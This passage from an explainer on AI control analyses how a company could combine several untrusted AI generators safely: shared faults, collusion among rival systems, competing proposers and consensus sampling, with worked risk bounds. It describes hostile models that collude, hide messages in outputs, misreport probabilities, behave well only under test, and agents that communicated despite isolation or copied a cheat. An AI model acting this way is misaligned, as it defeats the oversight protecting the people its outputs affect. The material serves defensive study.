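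Different training data should matter more, but outsiders can seldom check for it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but say secrecy about training makes this hard to confirm. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Including two such models in a draw would in effect count one source twice.

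The company can at least test for this by giving two generators 1,000 old scheduling problems with known traps. If each generator falls into a trap on 5 per cent of the problems, and their failures are independent, both would fail on the same problem only two or three times. If both fail on 25 of the same problems, the second generator adds much less protection than it appears to. The test covers only known traps, and a hostile generator could behave well during it.

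Human planners, unlike a model from another developer, know the town and follow unwritten rules. One of them might remember the hospital. People also share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, but not necessarily the ones AI models share. Planners are slow, and they are a separate source only if they do the work themselves. A planner who asks a chatbot for a first draft may bring the model's faults back into the pool in a plan counted as human work.

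Conventional search programs have no aims and can run on public random numbers. But a program that looks for the cheapest schedule will find the shared trip to the hospital's two lines as readily as an AI would. One that samples admissible schedules at random does not favour that trip, though many of its schedules will be poor.

All these sources work from the same specification. If it omits the hospital, the omission affects every generator that relies on it, however differently the generators were made. Knight and Leveson removed ambiguities from their specification before their experiment, which excluded this kind of shared fault.

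### Can rival systems be kept from colluding?

Generators with different faults might still cooperate. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could prevent this even among systems far more intelligent than themselves. The essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts the argument and sets out the conditions that matter.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
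|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil the plan |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions with little visibility |
| Every system knows the situation | Systems lack that shared knowledge |

Drexler argues that the right-hand column describes ordinary good engineering. People who want reliable answers already have reasons to use several different proposers, add critics rewarded for finding faults, and restrict which parts of a system can exchange information. A fixed model that answers one question and keeps no memory has little chance to build trust with a partner.

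Drawing the source at random falls in the left-hand column on the second condition, because an honest generator cannot stop a hostile one. If two of five generators are hostile, they succeed 40 per cent of the time whether or not the other three are honest. To make collusion fragile, the company has to add critics, any one of which can expose a harmful schedule. But a hostile critic with an unrestricted veto could reject 49 of the 50 schedules in a pool and so choose the outcome. The company should therefore act on an objection only if the critic points to something people can confirm, such as two lines off on one night.

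The main objection is that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if it benefited them. Suppose a system values complete success for its own aim at 1 and being switched off at 0. A joint plan that gives it an even chance of success is worth 0.5, so it will expose its partner only if it expects more than 0.5 from doing so. The systems don't need similar aims. On this view, they wouldn't need to exchange messages either, because each might work out from what it knows of the other that cooperating is better for both. Only systems with exactly opposite aims would gain nothing from cooperating, and the critics doubt that anyone can give trained networks such precise aims.

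Defenders reply that humans are also possible partners. A system that finds collusion risky could do better by siding with the people who control the hardware, and a system that is partly aligned with them has more reason to. They also point out that Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute the argument. This is logically correct, but a company has to choose a particular arrangement and needs reason to think that it works. One prominent critic accepted that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but doubted that such systems would be strong enough to protect anyone from what came later.

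The similarity findings weaken the case for diversity, the condition developers usually offer first. Two recent episodes involved communication between agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages despite their supposed isolation, and most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheat. These episodes show that a channel left open by accident can undo a plan that relies on isolation, though neither tests Drexler's design, which calls for diverse systems and opposed roles.

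Copies of one model are the hardest case because they react alike and may treat each other's success as their own. Drexler proposes counting them as a single source, denying them a shared clock, and re-running them from saved states under varied conditions, so that a deception has to succeed every time. Several such measures together look considerably stronger than any one alone, but nobody has tested them against systems that were trying to collude.

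### Proposers who compete to be chosen

Economic theory offers some support for competition among proposers, under certain conditions. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Shin, Rezaei and Hajiaghayi, 2023) extends the delegated-search model to several agents. Each agent proposes one option and gains only if the principal chooses it. The principal takes the best proposal and does at least as well as with a single agent who had found all the same options, so the guarantee of one half still holds.

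Dividing the options among competing agents can give the principal a much better result. For example, take four options with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and agents who all prefer whatever is worst for the principal. One agent holding all four offers the worst, which averages 0.2. If two agents hold two options each and offer their worse one, the principal takes the better offer, which averages 0.47. Four agents with one option each can only offer that one, so the principal gets the best of the four, which averages 0.8. If the agents collude, only the one with the worst option makes an offer, and the average is 0.2 again.

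Rivalry also helps against generators that can construct options. A single constructor never has to offer more than the threshold requires, but two constructors that both want to be chosen have a reason to improve on each other's offers. The company may then get good schedules without knowing how good a schedule could be. Hajiaghayi and Shin report a related result: when the agents are alike and know one another's options, some rule guarantees the principal a fixed share of the best value, even if the principal knows nothing about how values are distributed. This is impossible with one agent. In another of their models, the guaranteed share approaches 100 per cent as the number of similar agents grows.

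All this depends on agents caring about being chosen, and on the principal seeing what each option is worth. Two generators that share the goal of cutting the hospital's power have no reason to compete over whose schedule does it. If the company sees only the cost, rivals will compete on cost, which pushes both towards the single trip to the hospital's lines.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, drop the assumption that every proposer simply wants to win. Their AI systems advise a user who then acts, and each system cares about what the user does. None of them shares the user's aims. The condition is that a weighted average of the systems' aims, with no negative weights and give or take a constant, comes close to the user's:

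u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_k U_k(a, y) + c

Here u is the user's benefit from action a when the facts are y, U₁ to U_k are the systems' benefits, the w's are the weights and c is the constant.

In one example, a doctor consults two systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Drug A does a patient 5 units of good and drug B does 7. The first system adds 4 for its sponsor's drug, A, so it values the drugs at 9 and 7. The second adds 4 for B and values them at 5 and 11. The averages are 7 and 9, which are the doctor's own valuations plus 2, so the biases cancel even though the first system prefers the wrong drug. This requires every option to have a sponsor. If an unsponsored drug C does 8 units of good, its average is 8 and B's is 9, so B ranks above C even though C is better for the patient.

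Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, competition among AI systems can serve the user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would. The first version of the result assumes that such an adviser could lead the user to the best action. The second weakens that assumption for a user who reports beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness. In the third, the user tests every system and then uses only the best one, and the guarantee needs no further assumption about the facts.

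Several features of the model fit untrusted generators badly. It assumes that each system commits in advance to how it will converse and that the user knows what it has committed to, so no system can behave well in the test and differently afterwards. The results also describe a Nash equilibrium, in which no system can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, so they do not cover collusion, in which systems change their behaviour together.

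The experiments tested whether the condition is plausible. In one, a language model rated 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that represented the user and under 100 rewordings that represented imperfectly aligned systems. A weighted average of the systems' ratings came much closer to the user's ratings than the best single system did. The same held for film ratings and for real people's answers to opinion polls. The rewordings kept the core intent of the user's prompt, which makes their errors more likely to cancel out.

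Faults that the systems share don't cancel. If every system's aim is the user's aim plus the same bias and some individual noise, averaging more systems removes the noise but leaves the bias. For the electricity company, the condition fails if no generator gives any weight to the hospital's supply. No weighted average of their aims will then include it, however many generators compete, and competition gives none of them a reason to mention the hospital.

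## Consensus sampling: accepting only what several models would produce

Choosing a model at random still lets a hostile model supply its share of the outputs. Consensus sampling limits that share by accepting an output only to the extent that several models would have produced it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes the method for harms that no inspection of the output can detect, such as a message hidden in an image or a concealed flaw in a program.

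The method compares the probabilities of outputs and ignores their content. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the model's probability of producing the whole text. Adam Kalai (2025) points out, in a talk with the same title, that nobody can look at a picture of a cat and calculate the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat, but two AI models can.

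### A coincidence, a median and a copyright algorithm

Suppose two models, one of them possibly hostile, independently write exactly the same answer to a question. Using that answer is reasonable because the honest model wrote it too. Long answers almost never match exactly, but comparing the probabilities that the two models give an answer provides the same information. If one model wrote an answer that the other would have written with nearly the same probability, using that answer is about as safe as using the other model.

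With several models, one could assign each output the median of the probabilities the models give it, then rescale the medians to add up to 1. If three models give an output probabilities of 2, 3 and 900 in a million, the median is 3 in a million. A hostile minority of models cannot push the median above the highest probability that a safe model gives, or below the lowest.

How well this works depends on the *overlap* of the safe models, which is the lowest probability that any of them gives each output, summed over all outputs. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no output in common have an overlap of 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that if most models are safe, the median's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. However, nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median.

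The idea comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak's *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They split the training data so that each copyrighted work appeared in only one half, and trained a model on each half. They then gave every output the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescaled the results to sum to one. Suppose each model recites a work it has memorised half the time, and the two behave identically otherwise. The combined model almost never recites either work, because the model that never saw a work gives it practically no chance. In general, the chance of copying a work is at most the unexposed model's chance divided by the overlap, which is the sum of the lower probabilities before rescaling.

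Vyas and colleagues also tested a variant that draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is too much more likely under that model than under two models each trained on half the data. They added many copies of two pictures to a set of small training images. The unprotected model reproduced both pictures, but neither appeared in 2,000 images from the protected version, and the filter rejected only 3.5 per cent of outputs. Neither of the models trained on half the data was hostile, whereas consensus sampling also covers the case where some models are.

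### One round of the algorithm

The company chooses the number of models k, the number s that it assumes to be safe, and a limit of R rounds. It does not need to know which models are the safe ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that every model gives this output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
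4. Accept the output with that chance.

If all R rounds fail, the algorithm abstains, meaning that it returns nothing.

Suppose the electricity company has three models and sets s at 2. Model A draws evenly from 500,000 of the million admissible schedules. Model B also draws evenly from 500,000 schedules and shares 100,000 of them with A, so their overlap is 0.2. The 100 harmful schedules are spread evenly, so A and B each have a risk of 1 in 10,000. Model C is hostile and draws evenly from the 100 harmful schedules. The table gives each model's probabilities as chances in a million.

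| Schedule drawn | A | B | C | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in both A's and B's sets | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 75% |
| Harmless, in A's set only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Harmful, in both sets | 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 2 | 3,335 | 0.06% |
| Harmful, in A's set only | 2 | 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 3,334 | 0.03% |

C's enthusiasm for the harmful schedules counts against them. It raises the average of all three and leaves the two lowest probabilities unchanged.

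### The risk bound and the abstention bound

The chance of drawing an output in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. The chance of accepting it is the average of the s lowest, divided by that same average. Multiplying the two leaves

chance that a round ends with the output = average of its s lowest probabilities.

The average over any particular s models, including the safest s, is at least as high. Adding up over all harmful outputs shows that a round ends in harm no more often than the safest s models do harm on average. There are at most R rounds, so

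chance of harm ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models.

The proof does not use any description of the harm, and it allows the hostile models to behave in any way. The current version of the paper includes a correction by Anastasiia Struss.

If each round produces an output with probability Z, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. A hostile model can lower Z by giving no probability to anything the safe models would write. With three models and s at 2, only one of the two lowest probabilities for each output can come from the hostile model. The other is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities, so Z is at least half the overlap. In the company's case, half the overlap is 0.1, so the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for any number of models, as long as most are safe.

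| Procedure | Highest chance of harm, whatever the overlap | Highest chance of harm if the overlap is 0.2 | Highest chance of no schedule if the overlap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from a randomly chosen model | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 90% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 10 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 35% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 44 | 0.44% | 0.1% | 1% |

In the third column the risk levels off at 0.1 per cent. A sampler with no limit on its attempts would pick each output with a probability proportional to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it. Its risk would be at most 1/Z times the safe average, or 10 times the safe average here. A company that was sure of the overlap between its models could therefore let the algorithm run until it accepted an output.

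The limit on rounds matters when A and B have no schedules in common and C still draws from the 100 harmful ones. Every harmless schedule then has zero probability under at least two models, so the algorithm never accepts one. It accepts a harmful schedule about once in 10,000 rounds. With R at 10, the company gets a harmful schedule 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise gets none. Without a limit, it would always end up with a harmful one.

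The copyright algorithm has the same weakness because it always answers. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) constructs a case in which a user describes only the ideas of a work and receives the work verbatim. One model always outputs the work when given that description, so the work is the only text that both models can produce. The probability they share for it is tiny, but the algorithm rescales shared probabilities to sum to one and therefore always outputs the work.

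Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always answers can guarantee a factor lower than 1/Z. They also prove that no other rule can match consensus sampling on worst-case risk without abstaining more often.

### What is left for a hostile model to choose

Whatever the hostile models do, their effect is the same as if the safe models had written R fresh outputs at random and an adversary had then either picked one for the company or left it with nothing. The paper proves this by constructing a way for the adversary to choose that gives exactly the same results as the algorithm.

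Naming one of R + 1 numbers takes log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 3.5 bits for ten rounds and 5.5 for 44, compared with 14.3 for a generator that picks its own pool of 50. The hostile models, like the optimizer that had to choose from somebody else's list, can pick a harmful schedule only if a safe model wrote one.

The same limit applies to hidden messages. If a safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of spelling out a given message by accident, consensus sampling with ten rounds has at most a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of doing so.

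Kalai and colleagues tested this on images. They gave Janus-Pro-7B, a model that builds pictures from tokens, 30 short prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm. Two of the three sources sampled from the model normally. The third also hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. The hidden numbers did not visibly change the pictures.

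| Method | Prompts with no image | Prompts with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Image from a randomly chosen source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

No hidden numbers appeared, but with only 30 prompts, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 per cent. The test was also easy, as the paper acknowledges. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the hostile source gave its own image a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The abstentions fit the theory, which predicts that half of all rounds fail in this setting.

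### Long texts have little overlap

The risk bound holds even when the models' output distributions do not overlap, but the algorithm then almost never answers. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. In the experiments by Vyas and colleagues, two language models of 350 million parameters, trained in the same way on different halves of a dataset, had an overlap equivalent to about 0.85 per token. Over 100 tokens, that multiplies to an overlap of about one in seven million.

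Simple multiplication underestimates the overlap, though, because consensus sampling compares whole outputs. In another test by Kalai and colleagues, one safe source produced strings of 64 random bits, and the other produced 1s slightly more often, 52 per cent of the time. The overlap on a single bit is 0.98, and 0.98 multiplied by itself 64 times is 0.27, but the overlap of the whole strings is about 0.87 because small differences partly cancel within a string. The overlap still shrinks as strings get longer, and would be about 5 per cent for 10,000 bits and less than one in a billion for 100,000.

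Models may overlap somewhat more on real texts than on strings of independent bits. Two models may favour different punctuation, but a good model that has used one style for half a page will usually continue with it, so the difference reduces overlap once rather than at every comma. Consensus sampling is most promising for short or tightly constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. A maintenance schedule for hundreds of lines lies somewhere between a formula and an essay.

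### Ways to raise the overlap

Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to match a shared reference, which they call a *canonical distribution*, perhaps taken from a small model that is too weak to hide anything. The large models could give this small model short hints and leave the writing to it. A hostile model could use its hints to steer the output, but a ten-bit hint can make a harmful output at most 1,024 times as likely as it would be with a random hint. The large models could also check the small model's output, or be trained to produce good answers while staying close to the small model's distribution.

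Vyas and colleagues made their image models more similar by training them with the same sequence of random noise. Sharing the noise doesn't expose either model to the other's data, and the trained models produced similar images from the same starting noise.

Loosening the test takes fewer resources. Multiplying every chance of acceptance by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, makes abstention rarer, but it also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L. The argument for doing so is that a hostile model will rarely get near the worst case if it cannot see the other models' probabilities. It would be a bad choice for the electricity company. With L at 2, a harmless schedule in both sets goes from a 75 per cent chance of acceptance to certainty, but each harmful schedule becomes four times as likely to pass. Loosening makes more sense when the safe models give the same good outputs very different probabilities.

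Other researchers steer generation towards text that several models would produce, instead of sampling until such an output appears. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) combines two models token by token, so that the text so far is always about equally likely under both. In its tests, this reproduced much less memorised text than the original copyright algorithm. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps a capable but risky model close to a safe one, within a limit that the user sets for the whole text. It works with existing models without retraining. But the user has to know which model is safe, and consensus sampling is meant for people who don't.

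Models that divide text into different tokens are harder to combine. *Anchored Decoding* includes a version that works on bytes for such pairs. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) studies how to sample from models combined in many different ways, which could reduce the computation needed to find shared outputs but would not make them more common.

Raising the overlap can also do harm, because a shared fault adds to it. Suppose A and B each write the same harmful schedule 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is cheap, and their other schedules overlap by only 0.1. Half of what the algorithm accepts will then be the harmful schedule. With ten rounds, the company gets it about a third of the time, more than three times as often as from either model alone. The bound still holds, but ten times 10 per cent is 100 per cent, so it gives no protection.

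The method therefore suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause. In the talk, Kalai estimated that users might get round the safeguards of current models about 5 per cent of the time, and said that multiplying such a figure by ten leaves a guarantee of little use. A safe model should hide a flaw in a program far less often than that. According to the paper, the method should also protect better against back doors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against tricks that work on nearly every model.

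### Honest probabilities, lone ideas and repeated use

The proof assumes that each model draws an output with the probability it reports for that output. Suppose C always draws a harmful schedule that A and B could also write, but reports the same probability as they do, 2 in a million. All three reported probabilities match, so the algorithm always accepts the schedule. Each round has a one-in-three chance of picking C, so the algorithm no longer protects against the harmful schedule.

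The company can prevent this by running the models on its own computers, calculating the probabilities itself and drawing with its own random numbers. A customer who uses a model only through its developer's service has to trust the developer for both the probabilities and the random numbers.

The method also discards good ideas that only one model has. Suppose C were an honest planner far better than the others, and gave an excellent schedule a probability of 10 per cent while A and B gave it one in a billion. The chance of accepting that schedule would be about 3 in 100 million. Kalai and colleagues regard this loss as unavoidable, because the one exceptional model could also be the malicious one. Consensus sampling therefore lets the company use the outputs its models share more safely, but gives it little of what a much stronger model could add.

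The limits add up over repeated use, as a quantilizer's do. Twelve monthly schedules with ten rounds each carry a total risk of up to 1.2 per cent, and the hostile models can pass on up to 41.5 bits over the year. Aloni Cohen proves that, however small the copyright guarantee's limit on each answer, some models stay within it and still let a user reconstruct the entire training data by asking enough questions.

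### Removing the abstention

Frequent abstention is a serious drawback in practice, and Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) try to remove it in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. They also report that colluding hostile models can give almost no probability to safe answers, which makes the algorithm reject those answers more often and raises the relative chance of harmful ones. C carries out this attack in the company's example. The attack can increase abstention, but it cannot push the risk above the bound, which already allows for hostile models of every kind.

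The Reliable Consensus Sampling algorithm runs the same R rounds and records every rejected output with its chance of acceptance. It always returns an output, because if all the rounds fail, it enters a "trace phase". In this phase, it takes the rejected outputs with the highest chances of acceptance, up to s of them. It adds up the highest k − s probabilities for each and returns the output with the largest total.

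The price appears in the risk bound, which gains a second term:

chance of harm ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × chance that the trace phase picks a harmful output.

Cui and colleagues argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is above zero. But Z can be tiny. If it were 0.0001, the company would need about 46,000 rounds to bring (1 − Z)^R down to 1 per cent, and the first term would then guarantee nothing.

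The rule for the trace phase is also doubtful. With three models and s at 2, the "highest k − s probabilities" are a single probability, the highest, and a hostile model can set that to any value. In the electricity company's example with ten rounds, the trace phase starts in 35 per cent of runs. Most rejected schedules are ones that only A or only B could write, and these have no chance of acceptance, so the two best usually include one of C's. C gives that schedule a probability of 1 in 100, against 2 in a million for an honest schedule, so the rule picks it. The trace phase returns a harmful schedule about 93 per cent of the time, which brings the overall risk to about 33 per cent, the same as drawing from a random model. With 44 rounds the overall risk falls to about 0.6 per cent, because the trace phase seldom starts.

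The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* look much more favourable. Cui and colleagues built the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models answering harmful requests, then altered those probabilities to create the hostile models. They ran each setting 8,000 times. The safe rate is the share of runs that ended with a response from a safe model, so abstentions lower it.

| Setting | Method | Safe rate | Abstentions | Remainder: response from a hostile model |
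|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the models hostile | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Hostile models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The new method gives many more usable answers, but it also returns a hostile model's response about twice as often. Its trace phase starts exactly when ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained, which was more than 70 per cent of the time in these tests (see the abstention column). The supposedly negligible term therefore covered most of the answers.

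The safe rate is an imperfect measure because it is based on which model wrote a response, and consensus sampling may rightly accept a hostile model's output that the safe models would also have written. The simulated attackers were altered copies of the safe models and did not concentrate on a few harmful outputs as C does.

Cui and colleagues add a feedback step in which, when someone judges a past response unsafe, the model that gave it the highest probability is excluded from similar tasks. In their simulations, this step identified an unsafe model about 90 per cent of the time. It could help with harms that people discover, but not with a message that nobody finds. For models that do not reveal probabilities, Cui and colleagues suggest asking each one to score the candidates. A hostile model could report any score, so the proof would no longer apply.

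A company that must have an answer would do better to increase the number of rounds and keep an outside fallback, such as last year's schedule. With a fallback, abstention reduces quality somewhat but doesn't make the company less safe.

### Before or after the formal check

Consensus sampling needs no specification, so it can cover harms that the verifier misses, while the verifier catches faults that all the models share. The simplest arrangement is to run the verifier on the output of consensus sampling. If the schedule fails verification, the company has to run the sampler again, and each new run adds to the risk.

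The company could instead run the verifier inside the loop, before comparing probabilities, and reject any candidate that fails. Kalai and colleagues note that their guarantees still hold if a model sometimes returns nothing, and a schedule that fails the check can be treated as no output. The bound on harm stays at R times the safe models' average risk, but only schedules that pass the check now count towards the overlap.

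Suppose only a tenth of the safe models' schedules pass. Among those that pass, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the overlap is 0.2, as before. Over all the schedules the models write, the risk is 1 in 100,000 and the overlap is 0.02. The company needs about 460 rounds to bring abstention down to 1 per cent, and its risk is at most 0.46 per cent, almost the same as with 44 rounds and schedules that always pass. A low pass rate therefore increases computing time but hardly reduces safety, provided that the company counts failed candidates as rounds.

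The check can also define the target that the models share. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a mathematical theorem, where the canonical distribution would be a small model's output restricted to valid proofs. The small model would almost never write a valid proof unaided, so the large models would have to learn to write proofs in its style. Schedules already have a natural target, the uniform distribution over the admissible set. If a solver can sample from that set directly, the company does not need several models to agree. Consensus sampling is most useful where no formula describes the acceptable outputs, as with a program's hidden behaviour or the wording of a public notice.
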